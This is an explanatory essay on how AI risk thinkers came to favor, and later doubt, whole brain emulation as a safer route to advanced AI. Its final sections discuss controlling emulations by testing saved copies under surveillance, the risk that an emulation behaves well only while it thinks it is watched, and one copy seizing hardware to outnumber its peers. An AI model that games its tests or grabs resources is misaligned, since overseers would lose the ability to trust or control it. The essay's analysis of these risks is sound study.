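# Whole brain emulation in AI risk thinking: how a favored path lost favor

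## What whole brain emulation is, and three ways to favor it

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of putting a human mind on a computer. Researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a software model, and run the model, which would behave much as the original brain does. Many writers call the result an upload. No laboratory has come close to doing this with a human brain.

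From the 1990s to the early 2010s, many people who worried about the dangers of advanced AI discussed both emulation and programmed AI as serious routes to machines of human ability, and some hoped emulation would get there first. Most AI risk writers now think emulation is too slow, because they expect AI to match people decades before anyone can copy a brain.

In early 2025, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 AI researchers, philosophers, forecasters and others which kind of computer system would be the first to have subjective experience, and reported the results in *Futures with Digital Minds*. The median answer was 50% for machine learning systems, 15% for brain simulations, and 20% for no such system ever existing. But respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely kind to be capable of experience in principle, at 88% against 70% for machine learning. This is indirect evidence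 of opinion about routes to human-level ability, since the question was about conscious machines. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously.

### Emulation, de novo AI and neuromorphic AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares three routes to it. On the de novo route, programmers devise algorithms that yield intelligence without copying them from a brain. The main example is today's deep learning systems, which learn from data using an architecture that engineers choose. On the neuromorphic route, researchers study the human brain and copy some key features of its design. On the emulation route, they copy the brain of one particular person.

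De novo AI, neuromorphic AI and emulations differ in where the detail in the finished system comes from. In de novo AI it comes from engineers and training data, in neuromorphic AI partly from general findings about brains, and in an emulation from measurements of a single brain. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) describes neuromorphic AI as "a partial brain emulation" and gives the example of a system with human patterns of thought but without human motivations. In engineering, "neuromorphic" usually refers to unconventional computer hardware that imitates neurons, but in the AI risk literature it refers to the design of the mind, whatever chips it runs on.

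Emulation also differs from simulation. *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for the technology, defines the difference formally. In a system whose state at time t is x(t), the inputs I and a rule f determine the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a rule g turns the state into an output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model of the system has its own state X(t) and its own rules F and G. The model simulates the system if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if F is also the same rule as f when each state of the model is paired with a state of the original, so an emulation has to reach the right output by the same internal steps.

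The strict version is hard to apply to brains because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny initial difference grows until the copy and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. A copy that meets this standard would do something the original might well have done, though not exactly what the original does.

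*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely make one up, because a diary holds far less information than the writer's brain. An emulation would have the memory or would report that it had none.

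Three cases show where the borders run.

An emulation in the full sense copies one particular person's brain. If a laboratory successfully emulated the brain of a cellist who speaks Welsh, the program would speak Welsh, remember her teachers and know the fingering of her repertoire. Sandberg and Bostrom call this level of success "individual brain emulation", meaning that the model's activity resembles the original brain's more than any other brain's, and that most memories and skills survive. They treat whether the copy is conscious and whether it is the same person as separate, harder questions.

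A laboratory could instead build a **generic human brain model** by pooling data from many people. It would have the human layout and the human capacity to learn, but nobody's memories. Sandberg and Bostrom count this as a lower grade of emulation, which they call "species generic". Eth places it between neuromorphic AI and emulation. If emulation means copying a particular brain, as it usually does in the AI risk debate, the generic model falls just outside that definition. The difference matters in practice because a developer who copies a known person can examine decades of that person's behavior, but a generic model has no such history.

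Convolutional networks, long the standard tool for recognizing images, apply the same small detector across the whole picture, an arrangement partly inspired by studies of the visual cortex. Everything else about them comes from engineers and training data. They are de novo AI, or at most slightly neuromorphic AI, since the difference between the two is a matter of degree. Their resemblance to a brain gives little reason to expect a humanlike character.

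How much of the brain a system copies matters for safety as well as classification. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) raises the concern that an emulated person may act less morally than the original because it would have new abilities and a very different environment. It adds that a neuromorphic system could be even less safe, because it may lack the safeguards that an exact copy of a human brain would keep.

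### Scanning, translation and simulation

Whole brain emulation assumes that engineers can copy a brain without knowing how it produces thought. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, they would need a database of the brain's small parts and the local rules for how those parts change from moment to moment. Intelligence would then emerge from the model as it does from the brain, even if no one could explain how. Bostrom later wrote that emulation "relies less on theoretical insight and more on technological capability" than other AI does.

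Emulation works only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, a level of detail below which the finer workings don't affect behavior. Computers have it, so one can reproduce a program exactly by tracking its bits and ignoring the electric currents that carry them. Turbulent fluids lack it, since small eddies keep altering the large flow. Sandberg and Bostrom say plainly that emulation fails if brains resemble turbulence in this respect.

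The first step is scanning. In the method the roadmap treats as its main case, technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice under a microscope. The thinnest fibers and the narrow necks of synaptic spines, the small bumps on which many neurons receive signals, can measure 50 nanometers or less, so the images must have a resolution of about 5 nanometers. Electron microscopes can do this, but their images reveal little about the tissue's chemistry. The procedure also destroys the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore list recording activity in a living brain as a separate capability from mapping its structure, because recordings show how neurons behave and later let researchers check the model.

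Translation turns the images into a model. Software has to line up the slices, correct distortions, fill in damaged stretches, trace every neuron and mark every synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another. The result is a connectome, a wiring map of the nervous system. A connectome is not enough to run an emulation, because it does not show how strongly a given neuron responds to a signal or how a synapse changes with experience. Finding those rules is called functionalization. For example, biologists published a map of the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, but in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom noted that the field still lacked detailed measurements of their electrical behavior.

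In the simulation step, a computer runs the model. It needs enough memory to hold the brain's state, enough processing power to update it, and fast enough links to pass signals between its parts. It also needs a stand-in for a body and its surroundings, to give the brain input and something to act on. Simulating the brain in more detail takes more computing power but requires less theory about what the larger structures do. Sandberg and Bostrom describe eleven levels of detail, from abstract modules of thought down to quantum interactions, and participants in an informal poll at their 2007 workshop leaned toward levels four to six. Level four tracks the firing of individual neurons and the state of their synapses. Level five adds ion channels and voltages across cell membranes, and level six adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules.

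Once such a model runs, its owner can copy it like any other program and speed it up on faster hardware. Emulation entered the discussion of AI risk because a thousand copies of an emulated engineer could work on AI design at many times human speed.

### Who the AI risk thinkers are

The debate began in the 1990s among a small group who called themselves singularitarians. They used internet mailing lists to discuss the arrival of greater-than-human minds, which many of them wanted to hasten. The economist Robin Hanson was writing about the economics of copyable brains by 1994. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another participant, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. The institute soon turned to preventing dangerous AI, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

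The academic side of the circle was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed from 2005 until it closed in 2024. In May 2007 FHI hosted the workshop behind the emulation roadmap, with experts in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. It worked closely with the Singularity Institute. In *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, a contributor familiar with the Singularity Institute's work describes "thousands upon thousands of hours of dialogue" between its researchers, FHI's and others, much of it meant for Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Such arguments later took place mainly on LessWrong, which Yudkowsky started in 2009, and on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members look for the most useful ways to do good.

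Mainstream AI researchers did not share the interest. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a guide to part of Bostrom's book, reports a survey in which he and Vincent Müller asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, allowing more than one choice. Emulation got 46% among participants at AGI conferences and 0% among the hundred most cited authors in AI. The people who changed their minds about emulation had therefore once rated it unusually highly.

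### Three claims that favor emulation

Someone who favors emulation may mean any of the following:

- (a) Emulation will arrive before other human-level AI.
- (b) The world would be safer if it did.
- (c) People should work to make it do so.

Claim (a) is a technological forecast, and its truth depends on microscopes, neuroscience, computer prices and the speed of AI research. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap gave estimates of when emulation might become possible. They thought emulation was easier to predict than AI in one respect: its goal was well defined and seemed reachable by extending existing technology, while nobody had a clear measure of how far AI was from success. They also listed AI among the technologies that might overtake emulation.

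Claim (b) is that humanity would do better to reach advanced AI by way of emulation than directly. One can believe it without any view on dates. The claim was popular. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon reports that the "vast majority" of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit thought emulation would allow a safer path to AGI, though the poll was informal and she gives no count. The comparison has to include what happens after the first emulation. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on her joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon calls a world with emulations unstable, since emulated researchers could build AGI faster than biological ones.

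Claim (c) is a recommendation, and (b) is not enough to support it. Extra effort must also be able to change which technology arrives first. It can't if emulation would come first anyway, and it probably can't if emulation lags by decades. Salamon thought the path through emulation "probably better" for safety but was most uncertain whether anyone could make it come first. It also matters what else the money speeds up, because emulation needs hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and progress in each of them also helps people who want to build brain-like AI.

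Someone who expects machine learning systems to match people at most tasks within a few years, and no human emulation before the second half of the century, rejects (a). She may still accept (b) because she thinks the world would be safer if the first machines of human ability were copies of known and trusted people. And she may reject (c), either because she thinks no plausible budget would speed up emulation by decades or because she thinks the neuroscience it funded would give AI developers useful ideas long before it produced an emulation.

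Similar combinations appear in the literature. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) cites a workshop that judged emulation potentially the most impactful neuroscience approach to AI safety but the least technically feasible, which is close to accepting (b) while doubting (a). The "current collective best guess" of participants at a 2011 Singularity Institute workshop was to reject (c), chiefly because they thought pushing the technology would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner. Eth accepts (b), but accepts (c) only if people can speed up emulation substantially more than neuromorphic AI. He reads Bostrom as leaning against (b) and toward getting de novo AI first, because humanity would then face one dangerous transition instead of two.

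## The forecast that emulation would come first

The case for claim (a), that emulation will arrive before other AI of human ability, has four premises:

1. The brain is a physical system that produces human intelligence, so engineers can in principle build another.
2. To copy a brain, they must understand its small parts, but not how those parts add up to thought.
3. Scanning, models of neurons and computing power all improve at rates that people can measure.
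4. Programming intelligence from scratch requires insights that nobody can date.

Forecasters can therefore put rough dates on emulation but not on de novo AI, and emulation will probably come first.

Few people in the AI risk debate disputed that the brain is a working example of intelligence. Bostrom argued in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* that because humans are intelligent, the software problem must have a solution, and that one way to get it is to copy the brain's.

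But the four premises alone don't show that emulation will come first. If nobody can predict when the insights that AI needs will come, they may come next year or in two hundred years, and the premises give no reason to expect the later date. The conclusion also requires assuming that programming intelligence is harder than scanning and modeling a brain.

### Early versions of the argument

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, stated that extra premise openly, supposing that designing intelligence from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people ever take on. Computers would then match the brain's processing power well before anyone could write software to match its abilities. Meanwhile, neuroscientists might learn to model a synapse, a cell or a small cluster of cells well enough to predict how it responds to its neighbors. If engineers then connected enough of these models in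 the pattern of a real brain, the whole should act as that brain does. Hanson compared this to porting a program, which someone who knows the programming language can do without understanding what the program does. In a footnote, he based his view of AI's difficulty on his nine years in the field and acknowledged that many AI researchers disagreed.

Most of the essay is about what would happen next. If an uploaded contract lawyer agreed to be copied, each copy would be a trained worker from the start. Copies would multiply until the wages of contract lawyers fell to the lowest that any such upload would accept, and the uploads most willing to live on little would come to dominate the population. Hanson nonetheless thought total wealth would rise enough to make almost everyone better off, given the right institutions for sharing it. He also suggested speeding up the technology, because hardware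 would get cheaper during a delay, making the eventual change more sudden and giving the first few people uploaded a larger advantage. That is a version of claim (c), though his reason is unrelated to the dangers of de novo AI. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* ("em" is his word for an emulation) expands the essay into a detailed description of such an economy, again assuming that emulation comes first.

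In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom argued that superhuman AI would exist within the first third of the twenty-first century. He estimated the brain's processing power by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. This gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, which he rounded to 10¹⁷. He took a lower figure of 10¹⁴ from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had compared the retina with computer vision programs that do similar work and scaled the result up to the whole brain. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, the best machines would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

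For the software, Bostrom proposed imitating the brain's learning rules and its layout at birth, then connecting the network to cameras, microphones and robot limbs so that it could learn as a child does. He guessed that the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules, and that neuroscience was close to knowing them. The result would be neuromorphic AI, since it would hold nobody's memories.

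The inventor Ray Kurzweil also based his forecast on the brain. In 1999 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second to get 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Foresight Institute's *More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit* reports his later view that brain science and computing were advancing so fast that by 2029 people would know how the brain works and have the machines to emulate it. His forecast therefore depends on people understanding the brain. All three writers expected the brain to supply the design, but only Hanson argued that engineers would copy individual brains before understanding how they think.

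### The 2008 roadmap's estimates

Sandberg and Bostrom quantified the argument by estimating the computing power needed to emulate a brain at normal speed. For each of their levels of detail, they multiplied the number of items a computer would have to track by the arithmetic each item would need per update and the number of updates per second.

At level four, which covers synapses and spikes (the brief electrical pulses that neurons send), the roadmap assumes 10¹⁵ synapses, ten operations to update each one, and 1,000 updates a second:

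10¹⁵ × 10 × 1,000 = 10¹⁹ operations per second.

This is forty times Bostrom's 1998 product, because it uses twice as many synapses, ten times as many updates and twice as much arithmetic. The roadmap prints 10¹⁸ for this level, so it contains a tenfold error somewhere. Given the roadmap's trends for computer prices, the error shifts the date by four to six years.

Level five divides the branches of every neuron into short compartments, about 10¹⁵ in all, and calculates the currents and voltages in each. At 1,000 operations per compartment and 10,000 steps a second, the total is 10²² operations a second. Level six also tracks about a hundred chemicals in each of 10¹⁶ compartments, which raises the total to 10²⁵.

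To get dates, Sandberg and Bostrom extended two trends. The computing power that a dollar buys had risen tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers. Their table gives the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough:

| Level | What the program tracks | Operations per second | Ordinary computers | Supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
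| 4 | Spikes and synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| 7 | Proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

The supercomputer dates look about seven years too early for a budget of $1 million. They fit a machine like Roadrunner, which reached about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 2008 and cost around $100 million. By the roadmap's price formula, $1 million bought only about 10¹³ operations per second that year.

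Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level five is enough, human emulation "should be possible before mid-century". On the trend for ordinary computers, that would require a much larger budget. They estimated that a $1 billion project would bring the dates forward by 19 years, moving level five from 2068 to 2049. Memory was less of a problem, since $1 million would buy enough for level four or five by 2019.

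The forecasters expected animal brains to be emulated before human ones. They estimated that the computing power for a mouse brain would become affordable 11 to 19 years before the computing power for a human brain. For a macaque brain, the lead would be 3 to 5 years. Their milestones run from a simple organism such as the roundworm, through an insect or snail, to a mouse, a larger mammal and finally a person. On this schedule, people would have years of warning before the first human emulation.

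The choice of level affects the date more than anything else in the table, and the only guide to it was the workshop poll that favored levels four to six. Of the thirteen participants the roadmap names, including Hanson, two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought that early emulations might need some elements from levels eight or nine. John Fiala, who introduced the levels, thought that level four was the coarsest that could capture an individual and that a full emulation would probably need level six or finer. On the ordinary-computer trend, levels four and six are 45 years apart, so people who agreed on "four to six" could still disagree about whether emulation would come in their lifetimes. Sandberg and Bostrom listed the right level among the main open questions and described the roadmap as a first draft.

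### Sandberg's 2014 simulation

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) replaced single dates with a range of possible ones. The Monte Carlo method draws uncertain quantities at random many times and counts how often each outcome occurs. Sandberg assumed that emulation arrives once there is enough computing power, a project with the money to buy it, a scanner that can image a whole human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model.

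Each run randomly draws a level of detail, usually within about one level of level five, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. The program then projects computer prices by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random sample of historical data, so progress eventually levels off. Large-scale scanning research begins at a random point in the next thirty years and takes about ten years. The neuroscience starts at the same time, but its duration varies much more. Emulation arrives when the last of the three, computing, scanning or neuroscience, is ready.

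Sandberg ran this model 100,000 times. Among the runs in which emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% came before 2040. In 20% of runs emulation never arrived because computing leveled off too soon, so the median over all runs is later than 2064. Computing was the last requirement to be met in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

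The results depend heavily on which data and curve Sandberg used to project computing power. With an older dataset from the economist William Nordhaus, the median among successful runs was 2059, but 51% of runs never succeeded. When he used an exponential curve with no ceiling, the median moved to 2115, because a single exponential follows the slower long-term trend and misses the faster progress after 2000.

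Hanson had objected to the ceiling in an earlier version of the paper. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he called it "crazy implausible" that the cost of artificial computing would soon stop falling for good while still far above the cost of the brain's own biology. He also pointed out that Sandberg's budget never grows, which amounts to assuming that the economy stops growing. The exponential version partly addresses his objections. With no ceiling, computing always becomes cheap enough in the end, so emulation is more certain, but it arrives half a century later and, on this data, is much less likely to come before AI.

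Sandberg advised readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", since they mostly combine his own guesses. He was most doubtful about neuroscience. He thought there was probably no way to estimate how long interpreting scans would take, because nobody can tell which past projects it resembles until much of the work is done.

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, by Sandberg and Bostrom, sorts the technologies that emulation needs by what drives them. Mass markets drive computing, and research budgets drive microscopes and image processing. But a few tasks, such as handling large amounts of brain tissue and working out from an image how a synapse behaves, matter to almost nobody except people who want emulations. The roadmap calls these tasks the hardest to forecast and adds that money speeds up computing and scanning more easily than it speeds up understanding. So emulation, like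 AI, depends partly on discoveries that nobody can date, which weakens the premise that it runs on a measurable schedule. Computing is the part with a reliable trend, and cheaper computing helps AI developers too.

The simulation also suggests that forecasters could easily fail to see emulation coming. When computing is the last obstacle, working emulations of smaller animals give plenty of notice. But if neuroscience is the last obstacle, the breakthrough may come suddenly, after decades in which most people thought the field was making no progress. By then computers may be so cheap that $1 million would run many copies of an emulation at once. In the top quarter of such cases, that sum would run several billion copies or more, and in the top tenth at least 10¹⁶, though Sandberg was unsure how plausible these cases are.

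### Jones's objection about molecules

The physicist Richard Jones, who studies biological structures at the molecular scale, attacked the premise that engineers need only understand the brain's parts. In *Your mind will not be uploaded*, a 2014 post on his blog Soft Machines, he granted that researchers would probably map all the connections of a dead human brain within decades. But he argued that a wiring map does not record the positions or states of the molecules in each synapse. The equations that describe synapses need different settings for each one, and those settings change as the brain learns. Without a molecular theory, someone would have to measure the settings one by one, which nobody can do in a living brain.

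Jones compared the brain with the processor in a mobile phone. No two chips have the same arrangement of atoms, yet engineers can predict a chip's output perfectly because they designed its circuits to produce ones and zeros despite small physical differences. Nobody designed the brain, so Jones saw no reason to expect it to have a layer of logic that is unaffected by such differences. He thought the brain's basic unit of processing was the molecule. Proteins change shape when their surroundings change, and this is how ion channels open, synapses release their chemicals and connections strengthen. Even a single-celled amoeba responds to its surroundings this way, and neurons inherited the same machinery. He concluded that a true simulation would have to model the brain's molecules, which no foreseeable computer could do.

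Sandberg and Bostrom had raised the same issue in 2008 as the question of scale separation, and their treatment is the closest thing to a reply. They thought a program might simulate a synapse's effects without its detailed chemistry, or track the concentration of a substance instead of its individual molecules. To find out, they proposed modeling a small brain circuit at several levels of detail and comparing each model with the living tissue. If a coarse model worked as well as a fine one, researchers could ignore the finer detail. The model would need to reproduce only the functions of the tissue that matter for computation.

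Hanson had given a more general reason for optimism in 1994, arguing that brain states are stable against small disturbances, so a good enough model of the brain's parts should exist, though it might be hard to find. Jones's own account of the cell lends this some support. He stressed that water molecules constantly jostle every protein in the brain, which makes its chemistry random. A brain could hardly work under those conditions if it depended on the exact position of every molecule, so some kind of average must be enough.

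Hanson's argument shows only that single molecules can probably be left out, not that a model of spikes and synapses is enough. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's sensory decisions, so small causes sometimes have large effects. Even if averages over molecules are enough, they may differ at every synapse, and a scan would then have to reveal them. Hanson's argument does not solve this problem, which is called functionalization.

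According to the roadmap's table, the computing becomes affordable between 2048 and 2093 if emulation requires simulating concentrations of proteins, and in the twenty-second century or later if it requires simulating single molecules. Jones was confident that nobody now alive will be uploaded, but tentative about whether uploading is impossible in principle. His argument bears on claim (a) even if uploading is possible, because if he is right about even part of the molecular detail, emulation is delayed by decades and AI has that much longer to arrive first.

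### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the difficulty of AI

Hanson later defended the forecast's premise about AI. In *How Good 99% Brains?*, another post on Overcoming Bias, he asked how close neuroscientists are to understanding the brain if they understand, say, a quarter of its volume. He distinguished measuring a part of a piece of software by its lines of code, which roughly indicate how much knowledge it contains, from measuring it by the computing resources it uses. The two can differ greatly. For example, a video player spends most of its processing time in a short stretch of code that decodes the picture, while its menus, settings and error handling take up most of the program.

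Hanson argued that a brain region's volume reflects the resources it uses, because all regions are about equally active. The regions that scientists understand first are probably the simplest, with the least "code". A quarter of the volume might therefore contain 1% of the code or less, and someone who understood 99% of the volume might still be far from building anything as capable as a person. For this reason, he doubted that AI would come before emulation. Neuroscience on the way to emulation would reveal how some parts work, but AI developers would need to understand nearly all of them, while engineers making an emulation could copy the parts they did not understand.

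Hanson traced the disagreement to how much code the brain contains. People who expect AI first think it contains little, and that a short, powerful theory of intelligence will bring huge gains once someone finds it. Hanson thought the range of things people can do pointed to an enormous amount of code, and he summed up his view as "Content matters more than architecture."

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the future of AI at length on the blog Overcoming Bias, where both were then writing. Yudkowsky expected programmed AI before emulation. He thought a small team with the right insights could build a program able to improve itself, which might lead to an intelligence explosion, a feedback process that rapidly takes machine intelligence far past the human level. Hanson expected progress to come from many separate pieces of knowledge, spread across many firms and researchers, and thought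 emulation was the most likely way to get a whole mind's worth of that knowledge at once.

A reader who commented on Hanson's post offered a third possibility. Even if the brain contains a vast amount of content, as Hanson said, engineers might not have to write it. They could choose a fairly simple learning program, feed it large amounts of raw data, and let the complexity build up inside it. The commenter noted that machine learning had already beaten hand-coded methods on a wide range of AI problems, and expected this approach to succeed before emulation did.

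Today's deep learning systems are built this way, and their success has weakened Hanson's forecast more than any argument that intelligence is simple. He may well have been right that human ability depends on a great deal of content, but he wrongly assumed that people would have to understand and program it piece by piece. Yudkowsky was right that AI would come before emulation, but these systems owe more to large amounts of data and computing than he expected when he pictured a small team with deep insights.

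Bostrom's 1998 paper shows how hard this was to predict. He wrote that backpropagation, which trains a network by working backward from its errors to adjust each connection, worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well". He thought that learning rules closer to the brain's might do better. Engineers now use backpropagation to train networks with billions of connections. The premise that nobody could date the insights AI needed was true, but it was no reason to expect a long wait, because the key method already existed and even a careful forecaster had misjudged how well it would scale.

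### How widely people held the forecast

Emulation was a leading candidate among people who worried about AI risk, but they never agreed that it would come first. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995), Moravec called the direct imitation of nervous systems "very slow", partly because examining working brains is so tedious. He was no more impressed with conventional AI, which he thought had solved about a millionth of the problem, and he expected the fastest progress from a third approach. The Foresight Institute's write-up of the Singularity Summit describes speakers split between emulation and the synthetic approach, meaning AI built from scratch. Two AI researchers on the synthetic side, Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel, thought their approach could succeed before 2029, the date Kurzweil predicted, with enough funding.

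Bostrom, who co-wrote the roadmap, did not forecast that emulation would come first either. His 1998 paper relied on brain-inspired AI. In a 2014 article for The Conversation, he wrote that a full understanding of the brain was a very long way off, but that programmers might learn enough of its basic principles to build neuromorphic AI without getting the biology right. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, his book of the same year estimated that steady improvement of existing methods would bring the technologies for emulation within reach "by very roughly mid-century". Emulation would come first on that timeline only if every other route took longer.

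## The argument that emulation would be the safer first step

Claim (b), that humanity would be safer reaching advanced AI by way of emulation, needs its own argument, because emulation could arrive first without being safer. The main statement of that argument is a talk Anna Salamon gave on 4 August 2011 at *The Fourth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* (2011), about her work with Carl Shulman, her colleague at the Singularity Institute. Her abstract and the transcript that MIRI (2014) later released have different titles, but the AGI conference's *Schedule* (2011) lists a single talk.

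Salamon began with the danger of AGI in general. A software mind can be copied, run faster on better hardware, work with identical copies of itself, and perhaps redesign itself. Any intelligent system with goals will rearrange the world to suit them, and most large rearrangements would kill people. Possible goals also vary far more widely than the goals found among animals, so she compared designing a powerful AI that would leave people unharmed to threading a needle. An emulation could also be copied and sped up, but it would start with the goals of a known human being.

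Her case that emulation is safer has four premises:

1. An emulation inherits the values of the person whose brain it copies.
2. Psychologists already know a good deal about people, so society can choose whom to emulate, and design institutions for emulations, before any exist.
3. Developers can test an emulation many times from the same saved state.
4. Emulations can run much faster than people, which gives them more time to work out how to build later AI safely.

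If all four hold, the first emulations would be less dangerous than the first de novo AI and better placed than biological researchers to manage the step from emulations to other AI.

The informal poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit, in which most workshop participants favored claim (b), is weak evidence. Salamon's abstract does not give the wording of the question, and people who attended the workshop were already interested in such ideas. Many may also have feared de novo AI so much that almost any alternative looked better. The result does match the view of specialists at the Singularity Institute and FHI around 2010, who broadly agreed that it would probably be better for emulation to come first, though they thought further analysis might change their minds.

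### Inherited values

The premise about values is that a human being is a safer bet than a mind drawn from the much larger space of possible designs. Emulated people need not be especially good for this to hold. In 2011 nobody knew what the first de novo AI would look like, so any estimate of its behavior had to be very uncertain. Salamon called emulations "a relatively known quantity".

Supporters also argued that emulation gives developers less opportunity to trade safety for speed. A de novo AI with carelessly chosen goals may still be very capable, and a company in a race will be tempted to release it. A badly copied brain, by contrast, will probably not work at all, and a copy that works well enough to be useful will probably have kept most of the original person's motives. If so, a developer has little to gain from neglecting the emulation's values, and the remaining precautions are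 mostly laws and institutions that people can prepare outside the laboratory.

Medical evidence counts against the all-or-nothing argument's assumption that a person's abilities and motives break down together. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, while small chemical changes alter mood, learning and personality. Antidepressants change how people process emotion, and a single difference in one enzyme measurably affects cognitive style. A model with slightly wrong rules for how synapses change might therefore produce a fluent, capable worker whose emotions and judgment had shifted, much as they might after long use of a drug. An employer might not notice or mind the change.

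In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) wrote that it would be reassuring if the first widely used emulations were mentally stable, loyal and humane, but he worried that gradual progress might produce less trustworthy ones first. So the all-or-nothing argument probably holds for severe errors and fails for mild ones, which a hurried developer would be most likely to accept.

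Another objection applies even to a perfect copy. People who gain power often abuse it, and an emulated person could have more power than any ruler in history, with thousands of copies working at many times human speed. Salamon acknowledged the problem by showing a picture of marching soldiers when she said that emulations have human values. Supporters of emulation proposed uploading a thousand engineers, psychologists, philosophers and others at once, so that if a few turned out to be dangerous, the rest could stop them. This works only if the decent majority has as much computing power as the dangerous few. A single emulation that obtained enough hardware could outnumber the other 999 by copying itself.

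The comparison with de novo AI has also changed since 2011. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* questions whether an emulated human would be more trustworthy than an AI system. Developers can inspect the internal states of language models in more detail than anyone can inspect a brain, and they put far more effort into shaping and testing the models. The models also learn a great deal about human values from human writing. This does not show that they are safe, since a model could know what people value without sharing those values. But Salamon's argument relied heavily on how little anyone knew about de novo AI, and people now know considerably more.

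### Choosing people and institutions in advance

The first of three mechanisms in Salamon's abstract is that society could use what psychologists already know to prepare for emulations. It could decide in advance which people would be good candidates for emulation. It could also use mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules so that people pursuing their own interests produce an intended result. For example, a rule might give each emulation more computing time when it reports a copy that has broken the law. Economists can test such a rule on people today, but nobody can test it on an AI whose motives are unknown.

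The choice of the first person to be emulated matters. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) argues that the first emulation will begin with that person's memories, personality and "internal value system", and so will shape everything that follows. The paper also treats superintelligence as an inevitable result of emulation, so on its account a poor choice would be hard to undo.

In practice, however, a wise committee might not choose who is emulated. The scanning method in the 2008 roadmap destroys the brain, so the first volunteers would probably be people who were already dying or unusually willing to take risks. Neither group is an obvious source of cautious guardians. Companies would also want emulations that earn money. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman expected the best candidates to combine high productivity with suitable values and a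 relaxed view of personal identity, because people who do not mind having copies of themselves deleted make much cheaper workers.

Such people may not be rare. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Shulman notes that the question covers only one successor, not many copies. Still, a company would have plenty of candidates who accepted deletion and could choose among them for productivity alone.

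A regulator or a single licensed project could choose the first minds to emulate more carefully than competing companies could. But very few people would then be making that choice, which is safe only if they choose well.

### Testing copies

Shulman's superorganism paper describes how testing might work. A developer saves the state of an emulation, which fixes its loyalties and dispositions at that moment. Researchers then put copies through psychological tests and staged situations while watching the software directly. If the copies pass, the developer makes as many more as it needs from the same saved state. Each copy works for a short time before it is deleted and replaced, so it has no time to change its mind.

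Investigators could examine an emulation more thoroughly than any employer or security service has ever been able to examine a person. They could offer the same emulated official the same bribe in five hundred different ways, each time with no memory of the other attempts. They could also look for slow changes of character, because ten years of an emulation's experience at a thousand times human speed would take less than four days. Salamon illustrated the idea with a picture of the Panopticon, a prison design in which a guard can watch any inmate at any time. She thought developers could place tested copies in narrow roles and make the whole system more predictable than any of its members.

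Testers can simulate a bribe, but they would struggle to simulate control over a country's computers convincingly enough to show how someone would use it. An intelligent person who knew about the testing might also behave well until they were sure it was over.

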